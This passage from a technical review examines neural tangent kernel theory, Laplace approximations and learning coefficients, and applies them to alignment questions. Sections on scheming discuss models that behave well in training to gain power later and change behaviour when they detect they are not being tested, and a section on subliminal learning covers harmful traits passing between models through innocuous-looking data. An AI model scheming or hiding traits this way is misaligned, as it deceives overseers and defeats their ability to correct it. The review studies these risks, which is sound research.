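where σ is the activation function, the sum runs over m hidden units, and each aᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1. Leaving constants aside, moving one unit's weights by a small amount δ changes the output by about δ/√m. If all m units move in the helpful direction, the output changes by m × δ/√m, or δ√m. To change the output by 1, each unit's weights therefore need to move by only about 1/√m, which is a tenth for 100 units and a thousandth for a million.

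Each unit's activation changes by a similarly tiny amount, so in the infinite-width limit every unit computes the same function as at random initialisation. The linear estimate also becomes exact in this limit. The curvature term is about δ²/√m per unit, or δ²√m summed over all m units. Since δ is about 1/√m, this total is about 1/√m, which goes to zero as the width m grows.

*Feature learning* occurs when training changes what a network's internal units represent. Units in an image classifier start out random, and some come to detect curves or dogs' noses. In the NTK limit, no individual unit can change in this way.

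Dividing the output by √m causes this, and a different scaling removes it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews one alternative, mean-field scaling, which divides the output by m and raises the learning rate to match.

| | Output divided by √m | Output divided by m |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the output of moving one unit by δ | δ/√m | δ/m |
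| Movement per unit needed to change the output by 1 | about 1/√m | about 1 |
| Curvature term at that movement | about 1/√m | about 1 |

Mean-field scaling also has an infinite-width limit that mathematicians can analyse, and in that limit the hidden units keep learning. So a real network's features aren't necessarily frozen just because it is wide enough to resemble an infinite one.

### Tests on finite networks

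Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested three practical predictions of neural tangent kernel theory. One concerns natural gradient descent, an optimiser that takes curvature into account, which provably converges fast if the network's gradients stay nearly constant over the region that training might reach. They checked this condition on a network with one hidden layer and just 16 data points, a case the proof was written for, and found that it still failed at a width of ten million.

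The guarantee of fast convergence may fail in this setting because the known bound on the change in the gradients shrinks only as m^(−1/6), where m is the network's width. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes a network a million times as wide. For a standard image classifier and 400 photographs, the measured value was many orders of magnitude too large for the guarantee to apply, though the optimiser may still converge quickly without it.

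The next test did measure performance, using *bandit* problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, sees the reward, and must balance trying uncertain actions against repeating good ones. One algorithm uses NTK theory to set the weight it gives to uncertainty. With three-layer networks, that weight quickly grew so large that the algorithm explored almost exclusively. On benchmark problems it often did no better than choosing at random, and raising the network width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant weight worked best. Wenger and colleagues point out that the algorithm's inventors had also used a constant in their experiments instead of the value from their theory.

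The remaining prediction was that wide networks would forget less of an old task when they learn a new one, because their parameters would barely move. This held for a network with a single hidden layer. It also seemed to hold for image classifiers trained only briefly, but mainly because the wider ones had learned less and so had less to forget. When the classifiers were fully trained on each task, extra width did not reduce forgetting, and the parameters still moved a long way.

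These tests cover architectures in use in 2023, and Wenger and colleagues did not study mean-field or similar scalings. A much wider network might still follow the theory.

Depth and the size of the initial weights matter as well as width. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, varied both in fully connected networks. With small initial weights, gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers. The kernel was nearly the same for every random initialisation and hardly moved during training, as the theory requires, but most networks with 20 layers could not reach a low training loss. With large initial weights, gradients grow from layer to layer. Deep networks could learn, but their kernels varied widely between initialisations and changed a great deal in training. The variation grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width.

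Practitioners usually aim for the boundary between these two cases, where the kernel describes average behaviour fairly well but random variation can still be large. Shallow networks had a stable starting kernel whatever their initial weights. Seleznova and Kutyniok warn that earlier experiments supporting the theory mostly used shallow networks, so the results may not hold for deep ones.

### What linearised networks still predict

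With a fixed kernel, a network learns a set of output patterns over the data, each independently of the others. These patterns are the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, and each one's *eigenvalue* λ sets how fast the network learns it. After training for time t with squared error, the error remaining in a pattern is e^(−λt) times its initial value. At t = 5, less than 1% of the error remains for a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, while 95% remains if the eigenvalue is 0.01. Researchers can therefore use the kernel to predict, before training starts, which patterns the network will learn quickly and which slowly.

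*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) tested this ranking. The researchers labelled photographs according to one eigenfunction at a time, then trained both real networks and their linearised versions on the labels. Accuracy fell for both as the eigenvalue shrank, so the kernel's ranking was correct. But the linearised versions were more accurate than the real networks.

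In a second set of tasks, the correct answer depended on which side of a flat boundary an input fell. The kernel again predicted which boundaries would be hard for convolutional networks to learn, but this time the real networks did much better than the linearised ones. A user could tell from the kernel which of two tasks was harder, but not how accurate a network would be or whether it would beat its linearised version.

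Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues traced much of the difference to changes in the kernel. As a real network trains, its kernel changes in a way that makes the pattern it is learning easier to learn, with little effect on the relative difficulty of other patterns. This is why real networks fit their training data so much faster than linearised ones. On one of the artificial tasks, though, a linear model using the final kernel learned quickly but generalised much worse than one using the initial kernel. On more natural labels, the change in the kernel greatly improved some networks' test accuracy.

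### The kernel as a simplicity prior

Alignment researchers became interested in the theory because training data often fit a bad goal as well as a good one. In a standard example, a game-playing agent trains on levels where a coin always lies at the far end. It may learn to go to the coin or to the end of the level, and either earns full reward. Which one it learns depends on what networks tend to learn when the data fit both.

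People often assume that networks prefer the simpler option, but this only helps if someone can define "simpler". The length of a computer program doesn't work as a definition. A very short program can check whether a string contains an odd number of ones, yet networks find this hard to learn. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, which came out of a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, proposes the kernel as a replacement. The predictions of a linearised network match those of a Bayesian reasoner that starts with a particular probability distribution over functions. Apart from a constant, the log probability of a set of outputs is

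−½ Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ,

where cᵢ is how much of eigenfunction i the outputs contain. One unit of a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 costs 0.05, while one unit of a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.1 costs 5, which makes it about 140 times less probable. To predict how a network will generalise, one can compare the probabilities of different outputs on new inputs, given the same outputs on the training data.

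The proposal is presented as only modestly useful for alignment. In a small example, the eigenfunctions were sine waves, and nobody knows how to express a question like "is this network deceptive?" in terms of sine waves.

Further checks also went badly. In the comments on the post, one of its writers describes training a three-layer network on five data points and comparing its output between those points with the kernel's predictions. At one point the kernel predicted an output of about 3, where the trained network had only a slight bump. Elsewhere it predicted a bump in the wrong direction. The writer suspected a mistake in the code or in their understanding of the theory, so the mismatch is little evidence against the theorem. But the first few tests had all looked right, and someone could easily have published the method after seeing only those.

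### Does it matter that the features are frozen?

Alignment researchers disagreed about how serious this defect is. In the same comments, one reader objected that a theory of neural networks has to account for feature learning, because networks classify images partly by using detectors for curves and dogs' noses. Another answered that a theory of generalisation only has to predict the network's outputs. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has no hidden units, but it would still be a good theory of a network if it drew the same conclusions from the same data.

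The second reader is right that a theory can leave out the mechanism and still predict correctly. But a fixed kernel leads to different predictions than one that changes during training, most clearly about transfer between tasks. If the kernel never changes, training on one task affects a second only by changing the outputs from which the second round of training starts. A network that had learned to use eyes to recognise dogs would be no better at using eyes to recognise anything else, and if the second task reversed the labels of the first, the earlier training would be a handicap. Yet developers pretrain networks because it helps with a wide range of later tasks.

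The features also change more than the scaling argument suggests. Jacot and colleagues note that the hidden units' collective change remains significant even as each unit's change vanishes. A weighted sum over m units can change by a fixed amount when each unit changes by 1/√m, if the weights are aligned with the changes. A linear probe computes such a sum, so it might detect something new in a network whose individual units look unchanged. But the kernel and the network's ability to learn the next task would still be the same.

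For many alignment questions, people also want to know the mechanism. For example, we can't use neural tangent kernel theory to predict whether training will give a model an internal representation of being tested, because in that theory training leaves every unit unchanged.

### Scheming and low-frequency functions

A *schemer* is a model that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument for expecting schemers. Many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. So, other things equal, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

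Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums. Gradient descent must therefore strongly favour some functions over others, so counting the possible functions does not predict which one it will find.

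The evidence for the main argument comes from experiments on real networks and doesn't depend on the kernel. In some of these experiments, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail elsewhere, to show that such networks exist. One of the cited findings, that wider networks generalise at least as well as narrow ones, is for a different scaling from the one in the NTK theorem. The failures of kernel theory in practice therefore don't count against the main argument.

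Near the end of the essay, Belrose and Pope make the brief point that networks have a bias towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it is no longer in a test, so the bias should work against scheming. They cite no kernel result for this. Kernel theory could support the claim that networks have this bias, since smooth patterns usually have the largest eigenvalues and a linearised network learns them first, but so could experiments on real networks.

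It is harder to draw conclusions about scheming from the low-frequency bias. Whether a function is low-frequency depends on which inputs count as close together, and feature learning changes that. Two prompts that differ by a single word can produce very different activations if the model has learned that the word matters. Language models constantly have to make such distinctions, because adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that a network's kernel changes during training in a way that makes the target pattern easier to learn, so a function that was hard for the random network may not stay hard. A low-frequency bias at the start of training is therefore weak evidence about how a highly trained model will respond to signs that it is being tested.

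In his reply, Carlsmith chose not to examine the specific claims about what gradient descent favours, though he thought they were a more promising subject than the merits of counting arguments. He argued that we may not learn much about schemers from the fact that networks don't overfit, because a schemer may pursue the same goal during and after training, and in that sense it generalises well. He also thinks simplicity arguments for scheming are weak, because the extra reasoning a schemer needs probably matters more than the simpler goals it can have.

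Another worry about deception does depend on how far training moves a network. Some alignment researchers have suggested that a large random network may already contain, or nearly contain, a part that models the training process and tries to get a low loss, and that gradient descent would strengthen this part because it predicts well. Under the NTK theorem, training can only combine functions given by the initial gradients, so something close to the finished mechanism would have to be among them by chance. Critics reply that early training strengthens simple features such as edge detectors, which then shape what the network learns next. This reply assumes that features change during training, which they don't in the kernel limit, so the critics can't appeal to the theorem either.

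### Linearising a network that is already trained

The linear estimate is more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because in fine-tuning the parameters usually end close to where they started. The formula is the same, but θ₀ is now the pretrained parameters. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a reason to expect a good fit when the new task is similar to the pretraining task. Pretraining has already aligned the kernel with that task, so the parameters need to move less.

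No theorem covers this use. According to *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025), several experiments have found that the kernel formula describes a trained network well with the kernel from the end of training, but nobody has a general account of when this works. Schioppa and colleagues found that influence estimates in BERT faded rapidly, which suggests that the approximation may not work for long. A developer who wants to rely on it can test it by fine-tuning both the model and its linearised version for the planned number of steps and comparing their outputs on new prompts.

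Lin used the same end-of-training kernel to look for features in two very small networks where the right answer was known. One had to compress 50 artificial features into as few as 10 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, correctly indicating the number of features, and the leading eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one. But the match was this complete only after Lin adjusted the weight given to less important features. The theoreticalue for this adjustment is 1, which showed mainly the important features, while 0.3 gave the clearest results. Someone who didn't already know the features would have had no obvious way to choose 0.3.

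The other network learned to add numbers modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours. Its solution uses waves of different frequencies, and the kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The second group appeared just as the network suddenly began to get new sums right, so it is a promising signal of that change. The first group matched the waves in the network's first layer, but it existed before training. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from the start. Because the first group existed before training, finding such a group in a trained network is no evidence that training put it there. To check, a user would have to compare the kernel with that of an untrained copy.

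### Subliminal learning: one step and many

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the original model came to prefer owls too after being fine-tuned on those numbers. This is a problem for developers who train models on other models' output, because a harmful trait could pass from one model to another even if every document looks harmless.

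Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about it, which uses the same linearisation. Suppose a teacher model starts at θ₀ and takes one small gradient step on a loss L that rewards the trait, so its parameters change by Δ = −η∇L(θ₀). A student also starts at θ₀ and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any input x. If J is the matrix of gradients of the outputs on x, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error, the student's step is αJᵀJΔ, where α is its step size. To first order, the student's loss on the trait changes by

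∇L(θ₀)·(αJᵀJΔ) = −(α/η)‖JΔ‖².

This can't be positive, whatever x is. To first order, then, imitating the teacher on random numbers can't push the student away from the trait. But the effect may be zero or too small to notice, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear.

The theorem evaluates every gradient at the shared starting point, but real models take thousands of steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after training leaves that point, using small image networks with one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for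 guessing.

The student's steps helped with digits 78% of the time, but only slightly. The average cosine between the student's training gradient and the digit gradient was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful component from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. The intervention blocks any first-order improvement on digits by design, so the drop shows only that higher-order effects could not produce the learning on their own. In this small network, the theorem's mechanism still operated far outside the conditions of its proof.

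*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of network with a kernel that links the spare outputs to the digit outputs. For a single step, it again finds that the effect can't be harmful. Over many steps, the parameters drift and training examples interfere with one another, so the exact result no longer holds, although the paper argues that a helpful part of the effect remains. Its theory also correctly predicted that more spare outputs would transmit more of the teacher's ability.

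The theorem fits language models much less well. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied teachers that got their preference from a prompt such as "You love cats". These teachers have exactly the same parameters as the original model, so Δ is zero and the theorem makes no prediction. The students acquired the preference anyway. Blank and colleagues found that the prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its data stopped nearly all the transfer.

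The theorem covers plain gradient steps, but plain stochastic gradient descent failed to transmit the preference because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated each update. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts the step size for each parameter and did transmit it. A kernel calculation for fine-tuning that assumed plain gradient descent would have missed this effect. The preference also transferred only when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, not when they fine-tuned the whole model.

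A developer therefore can't use the theorem to rule out transfer when its conditions fail. Mitigations also need separate tests. One method, which holds the student close to the original model early in training, had suppressed subliminal learning in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit networks it only lowered accuracy from 55% to 49%. The most useful predictor so far of which preferences will transfer is how strongly a steering vector can induce them. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on the model Qwen2.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.75 between this strength and how strongly a student acquired each preference. The steering vectors for four animals had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. Peacocks seemed to be an exception, because their vector worked well but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data. The preference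 appeared after ten passes.

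## Laplace approximations: measuring uncertainty and comparing models

Training ends with one set of parameters, but many other settings usually fit the data about as well. If those settings give different predictions for a new input, the model's answer is doubtful, and a developer may want a person to check it. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the parameters could move without making the fit much worse. It uses a second-order Taylor estimate of the loss around the trained parameters, whereas neural tangent kernel arguments use a first-order estimate of the network's output. The same calculation also gives a score for comparing models. For neural networks, the approximation's guarantee fails both for measuring uncertainty and for comparing models, but the consequences differ.

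### From one peak to error bars and a penalty

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* φ(w) describes how plausible each parameter setting w is before anyone sees the data, and the *posterior* describes how plausible it is afterwards. If L(w) is the average loss on n data points, measured as a negative log probability, the posterior is proportional to

exp(−nL(w)) φ(w).

Call its peak ŵ. The slope there is zero, so a second-order expansion of the log posterior leaves only the height of the peak and a curvature term:

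log posterior(w) ≈ log posterior(ŵ) − ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ).

Here H is the Hessian of nL(w) − log φ(w), so it grows with the amount of data. The right-hand side is the logarithm of a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance H⁻¹. The error bars on a prediction come from its gradient g with respect to the parameters. A small parameter change alters the prediction by g·(w − ŵ), so the prediction has variance gᵀH⁻¹g.

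The score for comparing models is the *marginal likelihood*, or *evidence*, which is the probability a model gives to the data when averaged over its prior. Integrating the Gaussian gives

log evidence ≈ −nL(ŵ) + log φ(ŵ) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H,

where d is the number of parameters. If the curvature grows in proportion to n in all d directions, det H grows as nᵈ, and the last term contributes −(d/2) log n. Keeping only the fit and this penalty gives the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), a standard way to choose between statistical models.

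The Laplace approximation works well for a coin that lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. With a uniform prior on the chance of heads, it gives a standard deviation of 0.0458, compared with the exact value of 0.0453, and its estimate of the evidence is only 0.7% too high.

The guarantee requires a smooth loss, a single best setting with positive prior probability, a fixed number of parameters as the data grow, and upward curvature in every direction. Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameters always give different functions and its Fisher information matrix, a measure of expected curvature, is positive in every direction. Other models are *singular*, including neural networks, because if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020)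 points out that one would almost never choose a deep network under BIC because it has so many parameters, but that this conclusion is a mathematical error, since BIC applies only to regular models.

### Two losses without a Gaussian peak

Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss w⁴. The second derivative is 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so the formula divides by zero and gives infinite evidence. The true integral is finite. Substituting u = n^(1/4)w shows that

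∫ exp(−nw⁴) dw ≈ 1.81 n^(−1/4).

The log evidence falls by ¼ log n, but BIC subtracts ½ log n, so its estimate of the evidence is too low. The full Laplace formula gives an infinite estimate.

Real training stops near a minimum, not exactly on it, so the formula gives a finite answer instead of dividing by zero. With 10,000 data points, the true standard deviation of w is 0.058. The formula gives 0.29 if training stops at w = 0.01 and 0.029 if it stops at w = 0.1, although the average loss at the two points differs by only 0.0001.

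The loss w₁²w₂² is closer to that of a network. It is the loss of a tiny two-layer network with output w₁w₂x when the right output is always zero. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross, and no Gaussian has that shape. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1,

∫∫ exp(−nw₁²w₂²) dw₁ dw₂ ≈ √(π/n) (log n + 1.96).

When n rises from 10,000 to a million, this integral falls from 0.198 to 0.028, a factor of 7. BIC predicts a factor of 100 because it counts two parameters. Counting only one curved direction gives a factor of 10. The remaining difference comes from the centre of the cross, where the loss is flat in both directions.

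The posterior can be far from Gaussian even when a network's best parameters lie away from such a crossing. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, plotted the posterior of a network with two parameters and the output a·tanh(bx), and found this even with 5,000 data points.

### Measuring the bias

*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) compares BIC with the exact evidence in linear regression models with six parameters, of which only r independent combinations affect the output. In theory, BIC should underestimate the log evidence by ((6 − r)/2) log n for n data points. The measured coefficient of log n was 2.50 for r = 1, 1.49 for r = 3 and about zero for r = 6. For r = 1, each tenfold increase in data makes BIC underestimate the evidence by a further factor of about 300.

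Rao also wrote the same model in two ways, with three columns of coefficients and with six. Both versions described the same three-dimensional space, and their exact log evidences were nearly equal, at −297.53 and −297.76. The BIC approximations were −293.80 and −301.75, implying odds of about 2,800 to 1 in favour of the three-column version.

The full Laplace formula, with the prior included in H, is exact for Rao's regression models because their log posterior is quadratic. The prior also supplies curvature in the flat directions, so redundant parameters cause problems in a linear model only if someone simplifies the formula to BIC. A neural network's log posterior isn't quadratic, so including the prior doesn't make the formula exact.

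Murfet and colleagues tested predictions from small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They froze the early layers and compared predictions from the trained parameters with predictions averaged over the posterior for the final layers. They computed the averages with either a Laplace approximation or Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior. In their deeper network with a nonlinear final block, the error multiplied by n was 1.98 for the trained parameters and 0.84 for sampling over the last two layers. It was infinite for the Laplace approximation over the same two layers, as expected when two layers multiply each other.

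The Laplace approximation over the last layer alone also did terribly, with an error 200 to 1,400 times that of the trained parameters across four set-ups. This is puzzling because the network's output is linear in its last layer and the noise is Gaussian, so with a Gaussian prior the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and Laplace should match sampling. The failure probably came from the details of the calculation, such as curvature close to zero with nothing added to it, so it is poor evidence against last-layer methods in general.

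### What the practical fixes change

Software for neural networks never uses the textbook formula unchanged. The simplest fix is to add a constant λ to the curvature. This is called damping, is also used in influence estimates, and is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. In flat directions, the approximate posterior then has a standard deviation of 1/√λ, which depends on the user's choice of λ and not on the data. For the loss w⁴ with λ = 1 and 10,000 data points, the damped formula gives a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times too large. It also gives an evidence of 1 for any amount of data, but the true value at 10,000 points is 0.072.

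Another fix deals with negative curvature. For the squared error ½(y − f)² with a single parameter, the second derivative is

(f′)² − (y − f)f″.

The *Gauss-Newton matrix* keeps the first term of the Hessian and drops the second, which involves the network's own curvature. It never gives negative curvature in any direction, but it can give zero curvature, so users still need damping. It is the exact Hessian of the loss for a linearised network, so the resulting error bars describe that network rather than the one in use. The two networks agree at the trained parameters.

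The other obstacle is network size, which a *last-layer* Laplace approximation addresses by fixing every earlier layer at its trained values. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes last-layer versions as the most practical. They measure uncertainty about how to combine the network's features, but not about the features themselves. If a network never learned to tell two kinds of input apart, a last-layer approximation can't reveal that failure.

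*Kronecker-factored* versions use the same layer-by-layer approximation as K-FAC in influence estimates. They can cover all the layers but ignore correlations between them. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) explains that a layer connecting D units to G units needs memory for about D² + G² numbers instead of D²G². With 4,096 units on each side, that is 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which introduced a widely used software package, warns that the result can still be crude.

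### Calibration of fine-tuned language models

A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), pretrained language models are reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning on a narrow domain tends to make them overconfident. Averaging over plausible parameters should reduce this overconfidence.

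*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) makes this practical by freezing the original model and training only small added matrices. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to those matrices. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the factors still take so much memory that Laplace-LoRA has to compress them further, and that it needs gradients through the model for every new input.

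*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested Laplace-LoRA on the Qwen3 family of open models. The simple baseline was *temperature scaling*, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with one number fitted on held-out labelled data. The table shows calibration error on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Laplace-LoRA | Temperature scaling |
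|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.363 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.064 |
| 4 billion | 0.100 | 0.319 | 0.026 |
| 8 billion | 0.079 | 0.429 | 0.028 |
| 14 billion | 0.057 | 0.457 | 0.019 |

Laplace-LoRA greatly improved the smallest model's calibration but made calibration much worse for the three largest. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 88% of questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 12 points of its 43-point calibration error, and the rest was underconfidence. A developer who sent its uncertain answers to human reviewers would have sent them many correct ones.

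On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Laplace-LoRA lowered calibration error in all 16 combinations of four model sizes and four training-set sizes. So the method can help, but a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another.

Samplawski and colleagues also added heavy noise to medical images. Models with ordinary fine-tuning stayed confident in their wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA and other Bayesian methods became less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The researchers suggest that developers who mainly want calibrated answers would probably find it more straightforward to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

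### Letting the evidence choose the prior

The value of λ strongly affects all these results. A user can choose it by testing several values on held-out data, or by picking the value with the highest estimated evidence, which needs no held-out data. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) compared the two methods on RoBERTa-large, an older language model. Both used the same fine-tuned parameters and curvature, and differed only in λ. The next table gives the results for sorting news articles into four topics. The last two columns give the AUROC for separating news articles from film reviews using the model's uncertainty.

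| Labelled examples | Accuracy: evidence | Accuracy: held-out | Calibration error: evidence | Calibration error: held-out | AUROC: evidence | AUROC: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.398 | 0.854 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.360 | 0.885 |
| 256 | 0.615 | 0.887 | 0.311 | 0.044 | 0.396 | 0.838 |
| 1,024 | 0.842 | 0.902 | 0.474 | 0.030 | 0.745 | 0.892 |
| 4,096 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.145 | 0.018 | 0.946 | 0.922 |

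With 64 examples, choosing λ by evidence cut accuracy by more than half, and the model was on average more uncertain about familiar articles than about film reviews. With 4,096 examples, the two methods were equally accurate, and choosing λ by evidence was slightly better for detecting the reviews. The problem was milder on three sentiment tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, but with 64 examples the calibration error was between 0.35 and 0.39, compared with about 0.1 or less for the fine-tuned model alone.

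The formula suggests a likely reason. Setting the derivative of the log evidence with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = γ/‖ŵ‖²,

where γ is the number of directions that the data constrain. The width in each flat direction is then 1/√λ, which is √(d/γ) times the typical size of a trained parameter. This model had 786,432 trainable parameters. If a small dataset constrained 50 directions, the width would be about 125 times the typical parameter, and averaging over such a wide range would drown out what the model had learned.

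The derivation also assumes that ŵ is the peak of the posterior for each λ tested. At a true peak, the weights would be zero in the flat directions. But LoRA starts half of its parameters at random values, and training here included no penalty to shrink them, so ‖ŵ‖² includes a lot of randomness left over from initialization, which pushes λ down.

Linearising the network changed the best λ too. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues derived from the prior that λ should fall in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the width of the small LoRA matrices. When r rose 16-fold on the news task, the best λ on held-out data fell 16-fold rather than the predicted 4-fold. They traced the difference to the linearised network, which omits a term that the prior calculation depends on.

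This is one study of one model, and choosing λ is the least demanding kind of model selection because the network stays the same. Comparing networks of different sizes or designs relies more on the least reliable parts of the formula.

### Flat minima, volume and simplicity

Some arguments about alignment use this geometry to predict what training will produce. Parameters near a flat minimum don't need to be precise, so a larger volume of parameter space gives nearly the same behaviour. Training seems more likely to end in a larger region, and behaviour that needs less precision seems simpler. So if scheming required more finely tuned parameters than honesty, it should be less likely. For regular models, the Laplace formula supports part of this reasoning, because the term −½ log det H favours flatter minima.

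But flatness depends on how a network represents a function. If the two-weight network should output x instead of zero, its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute exactly the right function. The largest curvature is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second, so the largest curvature can't measure how simple the function is.

The total volume of settings that compute a function doesn't have this defect, but the Hessian can rank volumes wrongly. Murfet and colleagues consider a minimum where the loss curves in k directions, with curvatures c₁ to cₖ, and is flat in the rest. The volume of parameters whose loss is within t of the minimum is proportional to

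t^(k/2) / √(c₁ ⋯ cₖ).

Suppose minimum A has two curved directions with curvature 10,000 each, and minimum B has four with curvature 1 each. By the usual measures of curvature, B looks far flatter. Leaving out constant factors, the volumes are as follows.

| Permitted excess loss t | Volume at A | Volume at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.000001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |

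B is larger when the tolerance is loose, and A is larger when it is tight. The posterior's tolerance is roughly 1/n, so with enough data the number of curved directions matters more than how sharply they curve. At points like the centre of the cross, the learning coefficient replaces this number, because counting curved directions is not enough there.

Even a correct estimate of volume might not predict where training ends. Volume determines the posterior, but gradient descent starts from one point and runs for a limited time. Murfet and colleagues list the relation between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem, although some work suggests that the randomness of gradient descent makes it behave somewhat like sampling from the posterior. An argument about scheming would need evidence on this relation and estimates of the volumes of honest and scheming models, and the Hessian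 at one trained model provides neither.

### Why error bars tolerate mistakes that ruin the evidence

Error bars and model comparison both use the matrix H, but they depend on it differently. The variance of a prediction is gᵀH⁻¹g, so if a direction doesn't affect the prediction, an error in the width along it doesn't change the error bar, however large the error is. The log evidence contains log det H, which sums over all directions. If the width is 1% too large in every direction, the error bars are 1% too wide, but the log evidence of a model with 786,432 parameters is about 7,800 too high. A difference of 5 would normally count as strong support for one model over another.

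Users can also check error bars against held-out answers and correct much of the error by adjusting λ. In the RoBERTa experiments, this adjustment turned a harmful approximation into a useful one. Users can't check the evidence this way, because its exact value is unknown except in small or linear models such as Rao's. Even an accurate value wouldn't ensure that an approximate posterior predicts well. Wei and Lau showed that for *variational* methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, the estimated evidence can be close to optimal while the predictions are arbitrarily bad. A developer choosing between two models is usually better off comparing their predictions on held-out data.

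Held-out data correct the error bars only for similar inputs. An unfamiliar input may depend on directions in which the training loss is flat, where λ determines the width of the error bars rather than the data. The RoBERTa tests on unfamiliar inputs used an easy case, telling news articles from reviews. Good performance there is weak evidence that the model would be appropriately unsure about a request that looks ordinary but differs in an important way.

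## Learning coefficients: a corrected theory with its own unmet conditions

The Laplace formula fails when the loss is flat in some directions around its minimum. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces it with a formula that allows for flat directions. Alignment researchers use the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, to look for moments in training when a network develops new internal structure. Watanabe's theorem is accepted, but estimating the coefficient in a real network takes further steps that no theorem covers.

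### Watanabe's formula

The *free energy* of a model is the negative logarithm of its evidence, so lower is better. For n data points, Watanabe proved that it is approximately

nL(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L(w\*) is the training loss at the best parameters. Here λ is the *learning coefficient*, not the damping constant of the Laplace methods, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The remaining terms stay bounded as n grows. BIC is the special case in which λ is half the number of parameters and m is 1. In a singular model, λ is at most half the number of parameters and often less, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains.

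The formula gives the right answer for both losses where the Laplace approximation failed. The evidence for w⁴ falls as n^(−1/4), so λ is ¼. For w₁²w₂², the evidence is √(π/n)(log n + 1.96). Its negative logarithm grows as ½ log n − log log n, so λ is ½ and m is 2.

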